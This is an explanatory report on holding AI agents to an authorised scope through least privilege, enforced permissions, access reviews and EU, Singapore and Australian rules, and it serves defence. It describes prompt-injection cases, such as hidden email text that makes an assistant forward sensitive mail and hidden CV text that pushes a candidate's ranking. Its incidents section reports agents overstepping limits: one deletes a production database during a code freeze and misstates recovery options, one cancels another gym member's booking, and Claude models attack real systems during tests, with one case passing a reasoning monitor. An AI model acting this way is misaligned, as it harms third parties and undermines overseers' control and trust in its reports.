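# Enforcing the authorised scope of AI agents: technical controls and access reviews

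## AI agents, permissions and excessive agency

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, over several steps, towards a goal. A tool is a function the agent can call to read or change something outside the model, such as a database query or an email sender. Organisations use agents to sort support tickets, install software updates and deal with suppliers. Before an agent starts work, someone in the organisation should approve and record which actions it may take, on which data and with how much independence. This record is the agent's authorised scope. It cannot restrict the agent by itself, so organisations need technical controls to enforce it: the accounts the agent uses, the settings of the systems it reaches, and checks on each action as it happens. Because permissions tend to accumulate, organisations also need access reviews, in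 which a responsible person examines what the agent can do and decides which permissions to keep, narrow or remove.

### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text, so other software must carry out every action an agent takes. Suppose someone asks a mail assistant what the suppliers wrote this week. The assistant's software sends the model the question and a description of each available tool. The model returns a short structured text with a tool's name and the values to use, such as `search_mail(sender="suppliers", since="Monday")`. The software then runs the matching function, which logs in to the mail server with a credential, usually a secret key or token issued for the purpose. The server returns the messages or refuses the request. The software adds the result to the model's next input, and the model either proposes another step or writes its answer.

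The model outputs a proposed action, the software executes it, and the credential determines which actions are permitted. If the token allows sending mail as well as reading it, a request to send mail will succeed regardless of what the developer intended. A prompt instruction not to send mail makes such a request less likely, but the mail server will still accept it if it is made.

The server's check has two parts. Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorisation decides whether that party may do what it requested. To authorise a request, the server looks up the party's permissions. A permission is a right to perform one operation on one resource, sometimes under stated conditions. For example, a permission might allow reading the product table of a database but not editing it. Under the principle of least privilege, which is decades older than language models,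 a program or person should hold only the permissions its task requires.

Authentication and permissions need separate attention because an attacker who steals an agent's key can pass authentication as that agent. Agents prove their identity with keys or tokens, and attackers can steal these when organisations leave them unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them poorly, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six national cyber agencies wrote together. What an attacker can do with a stolen key depends entirely on the agent's permissions.

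Unneeded permissions are also more dangerous in an agent than in ordinary software. A conventional program uses only the permissions its code calls, and a programmer can list those in advance. An agent can choose any of its available functions at any step, so a single strange output can lead it to use a permission that nobody expected it to use.

### Prompt injection

Strange outputs can be accidental, as when a request is badly worded or a model produces false information, but someone can also cause them deliberately. Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads, such as an email, web page or shared document, that makes the model follow someone else's instructions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) defines the term more widely to include text a user types in directly. Planted text matters most for agents because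 much of their work is reading other people's material.

No one has a complete cure for prompt injection. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo compared the problem with databases in comments to ReversingLabs, a software security firm. A programmer can use a parameterised query to send a database its command and the user's data separately, so that the data never runs as a command. A language model receives instructions and data through a single channel, with no equivalent way to keep them apart. Each defence therefore makes a successful attack less likely but still possible. Steve Wilson co-founded the project that ranks these risks for the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. He told ReversingLabs that the community had once expected care to prevent most prompt injection. He now thinks that expectation was false, and that attackers are improving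 faster than models are learning to detect them.

### Excessive agency and its three causes

If some outputs will always be wrong or hostile, it matters what actions they can trigger. OWASP calls the weakness here excessive agency, where "agency" means the ability to call functions and connect to other systems. An AI system has excessive agency when it has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its intended operation needs. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* applies this definition regardless of what made the model malfunction. A hallucination, an injected instruction and a compromised fellow agent can all lead to the same damaging action.

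OWASP traces excessive agency to three root causes and illustrates all of them with one case. A developer builds a personal assistant that summarises incoming email. The assistant needs to read messages, but the plugin the developer chose can also send them. An attacker sends the user an email containing hidden instructions. The model follows them and directs the agent to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker.

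An agent that only needs to read mail has excessive functionality if its plugin can also send it. A read-only plugin fixes this. The same problem occurs when a team tries a plugin, replaces it with a better one and leaves the old one connected, or when a tool meant to run one system command can run any command.

A tool has excessive permissions when the credential it uses allows more than its task requires. In the mailbox example, the developer could avoid this by connecting through OAuth, a standard way for a user to grant an application limited access, and requesting a read-only token. OWASP's other examples include a tool for reading a database whose account can also change and delete records, and a tool that fetches one user's documents through an account that can open everyone's.

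An agent has excessive autonomy when it can take an action that has consequences without a person approving it. In the mail case, the remedy is to have the assistant draft each message and the user read it and press "send".

Any one of these would interrupt the attack, and OWASP joins them with "and/or", but they are not equally strong. Removing the send function works as long as no other tool can do the same job. The read-only token works even if the plugin is faulty, because the mail server rejects requests to send. Manual approval depends on the user noticing an unfamiliar address. None of them prevents the injection, so the attacker's message can still corrupt the summary, and the user may act on that summary.

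OWASP also lists measures that only limit the damage while giving somebody time to notice it, such as logging and a cap on how many messages the assistant can send in a given period.

### Why spare permissions make every failure worse

An agent's permissions limit the harm it can do in one failure. Better models and filters make failures rarer but don't change that limit, which an organisation can set exactly. Dave Hayes of the identity company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that an agent's permissions can be deterministic even though the model is probabilistic. Hayes said "you've turned a breach into a log entry" if a fooled agent can reach one record and not the whole database.

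The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors describe a hypothetical case in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts to reduce friction. The organisation reviews those permissions only at deployment, and other agents come to trust the agent's outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all the agent's permissions, including the ability to alter contracts and approve payments. This triggers no alerts because the activity appears in the logs as a trusted agent's normal work. Security engineers call this pattern a "confused deputy", in which a party with few rights gets a party with many rights to act for it.

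A confused deputy attack can also come from inside the organisation. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives an agent that installs security patches permission to write anywhere in the file system. A malicious insider without administrator rights asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. If the organisation had let the agent write only to the software it maintains, the agent would have installed the patch but received an error when it tried to change the logs.

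Least privilege removes only the harm that comes from permissions the task never needed. A procurement agent whose job is to approve payments can still approve a fraudulent one, and restricting its access to email or contracts will not prevent that.

### The rise in OWASP's ranking

In early August 2026, OWASP published a new edition of its list of the ten main risks for applications built on large language models (LLMs). Excessive agency moved from sixth place to third, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information. Unbounded consumption, the runaway use of computing and money, rose further, from tenth to sixth, according to a table in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). The text of that analysis, by a vendor of security testing tools, nevertheless calls excessive agency's rise the biggest on the list.

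The method also changed. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For 2026, the project collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and built classifiers to sort them; 6,639 records had enough detail. The practitioners' vote carried three-quarters of the weight and the incident data one-quarter. According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders reasoned that the list is a consensus product, which one noisy year of data should not override. A quarter is still enough to shift a risk by a tier where opinion and evidence differ widely. OWASP (2026) describes the exercise as a test of expert opinion against thousands of real incidents.

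The weighting mattered a great deal for some risks. Prompt injection would have fallen out of the top ten if the ranking had used incident data alone. The project kept it first and attributed the low count to a "defense effect", meaning that teams fight injection so hard that few clean cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if the attacks were rarer than practitioners fear. By contrast, misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record, and it finished seventh.

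Excessive agency's rank depends much less on how the vote and the incidents were weighted, because both supported moving it up. Invicti describes this as the move on which the two agree most clearly, as does Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, in a supporter's statement that OWASP published with its announcement. Third place is therefore one of the better-supported positions on the list. However, a rank does not measure how often agents cause damage, and excessive agency could have risen simply because organisations run many more agents than before, even if each agent is no more dangerous than earlier ones.

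Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disputes this diagnosis. He argued to ReversingLabs that an AI system can repair its own security flaws only if people give it enough agency to do so, and that restricting this agency makes the system less capable and less secure. He also doubts that anyone can approve an agent's behaviour in advance when the agent generates it anew on every run, and he would focus instead on detecting failures quickly and adapting to them. The second point is a fair warning against relying on inspection alone. The first is a weaker objection to least privilege than it seems, because a system that repairs its own code needs write access to that code, but the argument gives no reason to grant it access to payroll as well. Quick detection also comes too late for actions that an organisation cannot reverse, such as sending confidential email to a stranger.

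### What the cyber agencies advise

In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies from Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States (which contributed two) firmly favour restricting AI agents. They group the risks under privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure (how agents, tools and outside services depend on one another) and accountability, and give advice for each stage from design to daily operation. On privilege, they write that "strict adherence to the principle of least privilege is critical". They advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also recommend starting agents with little access and autonomy, then extending both in stages or withdrawing them after failures. The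 agencies suggest that an organisation might do better to drop some repetitive processes than to automate them.

This advice is cautious, and practice has already moved past it. The same document opens by noting that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support mission-critical work. It bases its case for least privilege on scenarios and established security practice, and does not measure how much harm tighter permissions prevent. The agencies urge caution because standards and evaluation methods are still immature. Until that changes, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise containment and reversibility over efficiency.

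### A recruitment agent

An employer that receives several hundred applications for a post might set up an agent to read and rank them for a human reviewer. The reviewer decides whom to shortlist, and the agent then invites those people to interview. The agent must not reject candidates, read salary records or change scores.

This task may not count as low-risk, since applications are full of personal information and a poor ranking can keep someone from getting a job. But it is an ordinary task, and each of OWASP's causes of excessive agency could arise in it without anyone making an obviously reckless choice. The connector to the recruitment software might come with functions for the whole hiring process, including one that sends rejections. The agent might log in with an existing personnel account that can also open salary records and edit scores. The invitation tool might accept any applicant's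 name without checking that a human has shortlisted them.

The agent also reads text written by applicants, who have a strong interest in the outcome. Suppose an applicant adds a line to a CV in white letters on a white background, telling the model to rank this candidate first and send an invitation at once. If the invitation tool doesn't check the shortlist, the applicant could get an interview before any human had opened the file. With that check in place, the hidden line can at most improve the applicant's place in the ranking. No permission setting will prevent that, since ranking is the agent's job, so the reviewer has to read the application itself before trusting its position on the list.

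## What an authorised scope contains and who writes it

An authorised scope has to be approved and written down. If a manager agrees in a meeting that the recruitment agent may also answer candidates' questions, but nobody records the decision, the agent can't later be checked against it. A developer's list of functions becomes an authorised scope only when someone responsible for the work approves it.

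### Scope, capability, permission and request

An agent's authorised scope is what it has been approved to do. This differs from its capability, which is everything it could do with its model and connected tools, from its granted permissions, which are what the surrounding systems let it do, and from a request, which is what a user wants from it on a given day. The recruitment agent's model could write a good rejection letter, and if the agent logs in with an old personnel account, the recruitment software would let it send that letter. Rejecting people is still outside the scope because the employer never approved it.

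Requests are harder to distinguish from the scope, because the person asking often has real authority. Suppose a recruiter asks the agent to check whether a candidate's salary demand fits what the team earns. The recruiter may be allowed to open the salary records, and the agent's account may have access too. The task is still out of scope, because the employer did not approve salary data for this agent. A user can choose from the approved actions or narrow them, for example by asking for interviews only on Thursdays, but cannot add to them.

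The record of an agent's scope should state its autonomy separately from the actions it can take. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology and media regulator, makes this distinction. It calls the range of actions that an agent's tools and permissions allow its "action-space", and uses autonomy to mean how far the agent decides for itself how to reach a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. A programming agent that can edit any file but needs approval at each step has a large action-space and little autonomy. IMDA also treats skipping a required approval as an unauthorised action, so an agent can exceed its scope even when the action itself is permitted.

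### What a usable record contains

The record starts with the documented purpose, which has to be narrow enough to exclude some actions. "Support recruitment" would cover almost anything a personnel department does, but "Rank applications for the reviewer and invite the people the reviewer shortlists" does not authorise the agent to reject applicants.

The permitted actions come next, and a bare name is a weak limit. "Send email" could mean an invitation to one candidate or a message to every applicant. Standard Intelligence, which publishes guidance on complying with the EU's AI Act, recommends a structured entry for each action:

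- its parameters, the values the agent fills in, each with a type and an allowed range
- its preconditions, which must hold before the action runs
- its postconditions, which the system verifies afterwards
- its reversibility
- its risk tier, which determines whether a person must approve it

Standard Intelligence uses the example of a recruitment agent that sends interview invitations. The parameters are a candidate, a time and an interviewer. The candidate must have "shortlisted" status, the interviewer must be free, and the number of invitations for the post must be below a maximum. Afterwards, the system checks that an invitation record exists, that the candidate's status has changed and that the interview slot is in the calendar.

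Standard Intelligence calls this action partially reversible because the agent can cancel within 24 hours, after which staff must step in. IMDA gives scheduling a meeting as an example of an easily reversed action, and emailing outsiders as an example of one that isn't. An interview invitation is hard to classify because it does both. The employer can free the slot, but the candidate has already read the message and may have booked a day off work.

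The record should name the data sources the agent may read or change and state how long it may keep any data. IMDA points out that access to sensitive data is riskier when an agent has persistent memory and can store that data between sessions.

Anything missing from the permitted list is already out of scope, but it's still worth explicitly forbidding the few actions that the tools make easy and that would do real harm. If someone later proposes permitting one of them, the prohibition shows that it was left out deliberately, and they have to argue against that decision.

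An authorised scope works best when it sets the agent's degree of independence separately for each action. The automation company Dayos, in a case study published by IMDA, scored every type of internal IT ticket on how bad an error would be, whether staff could reverse it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, with only the user's confirmation. For another 30%, it diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the fix. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include changes to permissions. The drug company MSD instead rates whole agents on five levels of agency and applies stricter governance to the higher levels. One rating per agent is easier to administer across 75,000 employees, but it can't set different limits for different actions, such as letting an agent rank applications alone but requiring a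 human decision before it writes to anyone.

The record also needs an owner who is accountable for the scope and can change it. IMDA would let an organisation tie an agent's identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. A named person is a better owner for the scope, because software cannot be accountable for a decision and a department can fail to make any particular person responsible for it.

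The last part is the permission inventory, which lists every permission the agent holds and the reason for each. Standard Intelligence describes a related document, the tool registry, which records each tool's interface, the data it can reach, its rate limits and the risk of misuse. The inventory instead covers what this agent's accounts can do with those tools. Its reasons have to be specific. A reviewer can test "reads applications for this post in order to rank them", but "needed for recruitment" would justify access to salary records as easily as access to CVs.

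### Deriving the actions from the purpose

Standard Intelligence divides the work of turning a purpose into a list of actions among three people. The business owner describes the workflow the agent will support as a sequence of tasks. An engineer then finds the smallest set of actions that accomplishes each task, counting every tool call and data change. Finally, an assessor checks that no action exceeds what the purpose requires and that nothing necessary is missing.

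For the recruitment agent, the business owner might list four tasks: read the applications, rank them, give the reviewer the ranking, and invite whoever the reviewer shortlists. The engineer would turn these into specific operations and leave out the connector's functions for rejecting candidates and editing scores. The scope is as likely to omit something the agent needs as to include something it doesn't. The owner may not think to list "look at the interviewers' calendars", because a human assistant would do it without being told, but the agent needs that access to choose a free slot.

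The assessor compares S, the set of permissions documented in the scope, with N, the set of permissions the task needs. Anything in S but not in N is excess, and anything in N but not in S is an omission. The assessor wants S to equal N. This comparison doesn't cover G, the permissions the agent actually holds, so S can match N exactly while the agent runs on an account with far more permissions.

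The method's strength is that nobody approves their own work. Its weakness is that no one can observe N directly. The engineer infers N from the owner's list of tasks, and if that list is too generous, the assessor may find that the permissions perfectly match a purpose that was too broad from the start. Standard Intelligence reports no trials showing how often assessors catch such errors. People tend to notice missing permissions when the agent gets stuck, but excess permissions can go unnoticed for years.

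### A record for the recruitment agent

The employer's record might look like this, with invented figures.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Rank the applications for one advertised post for a human reviewer, and invite the people the reviewer shortlists to interview |
| Owner | Head of recruitment |
| Data | Applications and job description for this post, its shortlist, and interviewers' free and busy times; the agent keeps nothing after the post closes |
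| Forbidden actions | Reject a candidate; open salary records; change scores; add anyone to the shortlist |

| Action | Limits on values | Preconditions | Reversible? | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an application | This post only | The post is open | Nothing to reverse | Acts alone |
| Save a ranking | One position and one short reason per applicant | The agent has read every application | Yes, the reviewer can discard it | Acts alone |
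| Read calendars | Named interviewers, next 30 days, free or busy only | The shortlist is complete | Nothing to reverse | Acts alone |
| Send an invitation | One candidate, one interviewer, one slot, fixed wording | Candidate shortlisted and not yet invited; slot free; fewer than 12 invitations sent | In part: staff can cancel the interview but not unsend the message | Acts alone after the reviewer's decision |

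| Permission | Reason |
|---|---|
| Read applications and the job description for this post | To rank the applicants |
| Create a ranking for this post | To give the reviewer the result |
| Read the shortlist | To check each candidate before inviting them |
| Read interviewers' free and busy times | To find a slot |
| Create interview events | To hold the slot |
| Send the invitation template to an applicant | To invite the candidate |
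| Change a candidate's status from "shortlisted" to "invited" | To prevent a second invitation |

The exact wording of the last permission matters because the agent can send an invitation only if the candidate's status is "shortlisted", and sending it changes that status. If the agent could write any value into the field, a hidden instruction in a CV could make it mark the applicant as shortlisted and then send a valid invitation. A precondition gives no protection if the agent can change the fact it depends on. Someone reading only the list of actions could easily miss this risk, which is a good reason to keep the inventory as well.

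### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act makes part of this documentation compulsory for "high-risk" systems, meaning certain safety-related products and the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. Those uses include analysing and filtering job applications and evaluating candidates (Simmons & Simmons, *EU AIA draft guidelines on high-risk*, 2026). A tool may still be high-risk when a human makes the final decision. It may qualify if it materially influences employment decisions (Angene, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, 2026), and an agent that ranks applicants very probably has that influence.

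The Act's nearest equivalent to a documented purpose is the "intended purpose". *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition, defines this as the use the provider intends, including its specific context and conditions. The provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation count as evidence of it. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority.

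Who writes the scope depends on whether the employer buys or builds the agent. If an employer buys a finished recruitment agent, the vendor sets the intended purpose and the employer should write a narrower scope that fits inside it. An employer that builds its own agent has to set the intended purpose and write the scope. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes a similar case in which a company licenses a general-purpose AI system, uses it to build a tool that ranks CVs, and thereby becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

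Vendors take a risk when they state an agent's purpose vaguely or exclude uses in name only. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) call for a description of the system's functions that leaves no ambiguity about its scope. Excluding high-risk uses in a clause is not enough if the product's examples or marketing promote them. For example, a vendor could not rely on "not for hiring decisions" in its terms of service if its advertisements show the agent sorting CVs. The draft is not binding, and the Commission took comments on it until 23 July 2026, according to DLA Piper (2026).

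Article 11 requires the provider to write the technical documentation before the system goes on the market or into service, and to keep it up to date. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. Annex IV sets the minimum contents. Those closest to a scope record are:

- the intended purpose
- how the system interacts with other software and hardware
- the human oversight it needs
- any changes the provider has planned in advance
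- its cybersecurity measures
- its foreseeable unintended outcomes
- the changes the provider makes over its lifetime

Article 13 requires instructions for use that tell the deployer the intended purpose, known risks (including those from foreseeable misuse), planned changes and oversight measures.

Annex IV does not mention a permission inventory, a structured list of actions or a schedule of access reviews. These come from practitioners' guidance, as do the three-step derivation and the common advice to review access at least quarterly. A provider could reasonably submit an inventory as evidence of its cybersecurity measures, but the Act does not prescribe that format. Article 11 sets no interval for updates.

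None of these duties applies to recruitment systems yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation's preamble attributes the implementation difficulties mainly to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

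High-risk systems on the market or in service before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of such systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. The law firm Cooley reads the exemption as covering further units of the same type and model as long as the design stays materially unchanged. The exemption may be little help to companies that keep adding tools to their agents.

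### When a change makes it a new system

Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. The modified system counts as new and needs another assessment. If a deployer made the change, the deployer takes on the provider's duties.

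CERRE describes a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The personnel department then starts using it to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance data, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Together, these changes are probably a substantial modification. It is much less clear whether the same is true if the retailer only extends the tool to all its advertised jobs, or uses the vendor's own settings to lower the cut-off for the shortlist. Lowering the cut-off alters no code but can change the risk. CERRE does not settle these cases and wants the Commission to publish criteria and examples.

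For agents, the most relevant change is a new tool. One of CERRE's examples of what can affect compliance is functions that let a system use external tools and act more autonomously. Standard Intelligence would treat every new action or wider parameter range as at least a significant change, and possibly as a substantial modification if it gives the agent more autonomy than the original assessment covered. That is stricter than the Act, which has no "significant change" category covering every added action.

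CERRE observes that providers have a strategic choice about how broad to make the initial assessment, because foreseen changes don't count. A provider may decide to include every function it could ever want. This conflicts with least privilege only if the agent receives those permissions immediately, and the provider can withhold the permission for an assessed action until somebody needs it.

The Act fits worst when nobody chose the system's purpose. CERRE gives the example of a general-purpose assistant that gains tools and planning abilities and is then connected to a company's systems. It might start contributing to hiring decisions although nobody deployed it for that. The rule on changing a system's purpose assumes that someone chose the change, and CERRE doubts that it suits such agents. A closed list of permitted actions would make such unplanned uses less likely.

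### Singapore and Australia on setting limits

IMDA released version 1.5 of its framework on 20 May 2026 and updated it on 5 June. The framework is guidance rather than law, and it covers permissions in more detail than the AI Act. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and data, its autonomy (for instance by making it follow a fixed procedure) and what it can affect if it malfunctions. It also recommends that each authorisation last only for a set time or session and that the agent be unable to pass it on. Under the framework, a central system should issue and track every agent's identity and permissions.

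IMDA adds, as a rule of thumb, that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. This limit is useful, but it wouldn't stop a recruiter with access to salary records from passing that access on to an agent, so the employer has to rule that out in the agent's scope.

IMDA also illustrates a different division of labour from Standard Intelligence's. Senior leaders define the permitted uses and the limits on data access, product teams design the agent to fit them, and security teams set the baseline protections. The illustration has no direct counterpart to Standard Intelligence's assessor, although in IMDA's case study of PwC Singapore a technology risk team advises on access rights.

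Australia has added guidance on agents to the AI technical standard for its government agencies. Like Singapore's guidance, it covers access controls and clear responsibility, but it focuses more on maintaining limits throughout an agent's life. Agencies should define what an agent may remember, for how long, and when to delete that information. They should monitor changes to the agent's authorisations and, when they retire it, make sure that none of its access remains. An employer could apply this last point by adding an end date to its scope record.

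IMDA acknowledges a difficulty for any written scope. Today's authorisation systems mostly use permissions fixed in advance, while agents in complex settings may need permissions that change with the task and the risk. Whoever writes the record can partly address this by stating conditions, as the invitation entry does with the shortlist, but only for situations they foresee.

### Rescheduling an interview

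A shortlisted candidate might reply to the invitation asking to move the interview from Thursday to Friday. Nobody listed rescheduling as an action. The purpose seems to imply it, since there is little point in inviting people who cannot come, and a human assistant would change the appointment. Rescheduling also looks harmless, and IMDA uses it to illustrate how easily an agent can correct a mistake.

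The agent should still pass the rescheduling request to a recruiter. If the agent may do whatever its purpose seems to imply, the model in effect writes its own scope while reading messages from outsiders. An email that asks to move one interview could just as easily contain hidden text asking to cancel another candidate's. Rescheduling also does more than send a second invitation, because it takes back a slot the employer has promised and changes an interviewer's day. The "not yet invited" precondition prevents the agent from rescheduling by sending another invitation. However, its calendar permission to create events could well include permission to move them, which would let the agent reschedule without anyone having approved it.

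Each refusal leaves a recruiter to deal with a trivial request, and if this happens ten times a week, people will start looking for ways around the record. It is better to treat the missing action as an omission and have the owner add it. The new entry might allow one move per candidate, with the same interviewer, to a free slot within five working days of the original date, and send anything else to a recruiter.

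Under the AI Act this addition is probably not a substantial modification, because the agent's purpose stays the same and moving an appointment has little effect on who gets the job. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, on the Commission's draft guidelines, similarly considers systems with purely logistical functions that don't shape outcomes likely to fall outside the high-risk rules or qualify for an exception. The answer could change if the agent decided whose excuse was good enough, or if the employer had already filled the post by the time of a late slot. A provider that expects such requests can avoid most of the doubt by including rescheduling in the first assessment.

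The employer may not need to give the agent this action. The invitation could link to ordinary booking software where candidates choose another free slot themselves. IMDA notes that fixed workflows serve some tasks better than agents do, and this looks like one of those tasks.

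## The difference between a stated limit and an enforced one

The recruitment agent's record forbids it to open salary records. The employer has enforced this limit if the personnel system refuses the agent's request for them. If the system would return the salary records, and the only obstacle is a sentence in the agent's instructions, the limit is merely stated. To enforce a limit, the employer needs an enforcement point, a component outside the model that can stop an action from taking effect.

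### The reference monitor and complete mediation

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out what a component that enforces access limits needs. The study was for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Existing defences kept outsiders away from the machine but did not protect against a malicious user who had legitimate access and could run programs on it. An agent that follows a planted instruction is in much the same position as that user.

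Anderson's solution was the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to reach data, a device or another program, the monitor compares the attempt with a list of what that user or program may do. The hardware and software that perform this check must meet three conditions:

- The check is always invoked, so no program can reach a resource without passing it.
- The programs it checks cannot alter it.
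- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know whether it meets the first two conditions.

Anderson applied these conditions to a commercial Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. However, programs relied on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system itself did not meet the conditions for a monitor either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to verify, and penetration testers had already defeated it several times.

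Anderson also warned against relying on such testers, because they can prove that a system has flaws but not that it has none. Likewise, if a company tries fifty hostile prompts on its agent and the agent refuses them all, the company still doesn't know whether a different prompt would work.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder turned the first condition into a design principle called complete mediation, which requires a system to check that every access to every object is authorised. This includes accesses during start-up, recovery and maintenance, and it requires a reliable way to identify who made each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that remember the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since. An agent that runs for ten hours on a token checked only at the start could keep working long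 after its owner withdrew the permission.

OWASP recommends that the systems an agent reaches validate every request from its tools against policy, and that developers not rely on the model to decide whether an action is allowed.

### Five controls compared

An employer could try to keep the recruitment agent out of salary records in at least five ways, which differ widely in how well they meet Anderson's conditions.

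| Control | Always invoked? | Safe from alteration by the agent? | Small enough to verify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff policy | No | Yes, but it blocks nothing | There is no mechanism to verify |
| System prompt | No, since nothing compares actions with it | No | No |
| Filter that is itself a model | Yes, if every action must pass through it | In part | No |
| Tool wrapper | Only if no other route leads to the data | Only if the agent cannot edit it | Yes |
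| Database role | Yes, for every query | Yes, unless the role can change permissions | The permissions are, the database software is not |

A staff policy can deter a recruiter from asking the agent about salaries, because the recruiter could be disciplined for it. It has no effect on an agent that looks up salaries without being asked.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before each user's request. The model receives these instructions at every step, but the same model both proposes the action and applies the rule. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) object to prompts as the last safeguard because an injected instruction that misleads the model about its task can also change how it treats its limits.

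A second model that reads each proposed action and blocks suspicious ones is better placed to enforce a limit, since it can stand between the agent and its tools. However, text written by the agent or an attacker can mislead this model too, and nobody can verify its behaviour on every input.

A tool wrapper is ordinary code that surrounds a function and checks the values in each call before letting it proceed. A few lines could refuse any request for a salary record. But if the agent also has a tool for running arbitrary commands under the same credential, it can reach the records without calling the wrapped function. A programming agent might also have permission to edit the file that contains the wrapper. Millstone and colleagues point out that hiding a tool from the agent's list is insufficient too, because the tool may still respond when called.

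A database role is a named set of permissions that the database server applies to every query made under it. If the role cannot read the salary table, any query that tries to read it fails, whichever tool sent the query. A database role comes closest to a reference monitor, although a modern database server is a larger program than the operating system Anderson rejected. The employer can fully check only the short list of permissions and has to trust the software that applies them.

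### Three incidents

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a programming agent from the company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, an instruction to make no further changes. During the freeze, the agent deleted the production database, which held the application's live data. The agent was able to violate the instruction because its access let it delete production data while doing development work.

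The agent then reported that restoring the earlier state would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data manually, according to Fortune (2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases and a planning-only mode for the agent. Tom's Hardware quotes Masad as saying the separation was meant to prevent such deletions "categorically", which a more strongly worded code freeze could not have done.

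In the Australian gym-booking case of August 2026, the gap was in someone else's system. A gym limited how far ahead members could book classes. One member asked an AI assistant to handle his bookings, and it reserved classes months beyond the limit. When he asked whether it could move him up a waiting list, it removed the person ahead of him, as ACS, the Australian Computer Society, reported. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the gym's system had no safeguard to stop one user from cancelling another's reservation.

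According to the Australian Signals Directorate's notice on the case (ASD, 2026), the member had not explicitly approved the removal and the agent could not reverse it. A narrower credential would have been little help to the member. The gym's server accepted the action from an ordinary member's account, so the gym needed a check on the server itself. Requiring the member's approval before each change might also have stopped the removal.

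The third case concerns Anthropic's security tests of its Claude models. Anthropic asked the models to find a hidden piece of information on a target machine belonging to a fictional organisation. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access. But a misconfiguration had left a connection open, and neither Anthropic nor its partner Irregular, which built the tests, knew about it, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems in three incidents, and Anthropic later found a fourth.

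Those prompts did not forbid the models from attacking outside systems. The phrase "no internet access" described a boundary, and because it was false, it gave the models a reason to believe that real systems were part of the exercise. In July, Anthropic considered that belief arguably reasonable. It revised this view in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, concluding that the models had tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and that one had attacked a company it recognised as real because it assumed the company was in scope.

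Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. In July, it also suggested that a prompt explaining which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. Its later experiments only partly support that suggestion. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. But in a simulated test whose only solution lay outside the stated scope, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

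The assessment also shows how a model used as a filter can fail. Anthropic ran the incidents through several monitors that had not been active during the tests. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Another monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning described the environment as simulated and the monitor treated that description as true.

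### How often agents break stated limits

Violation rates measured in 2026 are high, but the studies count different things. *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark for using tools under stated constraints, found that every tested model broke constraints in more than half of the instances, and the worst did so in 86.83%. Many violations were fairly mild, such as exceeding the limit on tool calls. *CCTU* suggests that models overlook such limits because training rewards them for eventually completing a task by trial and error.

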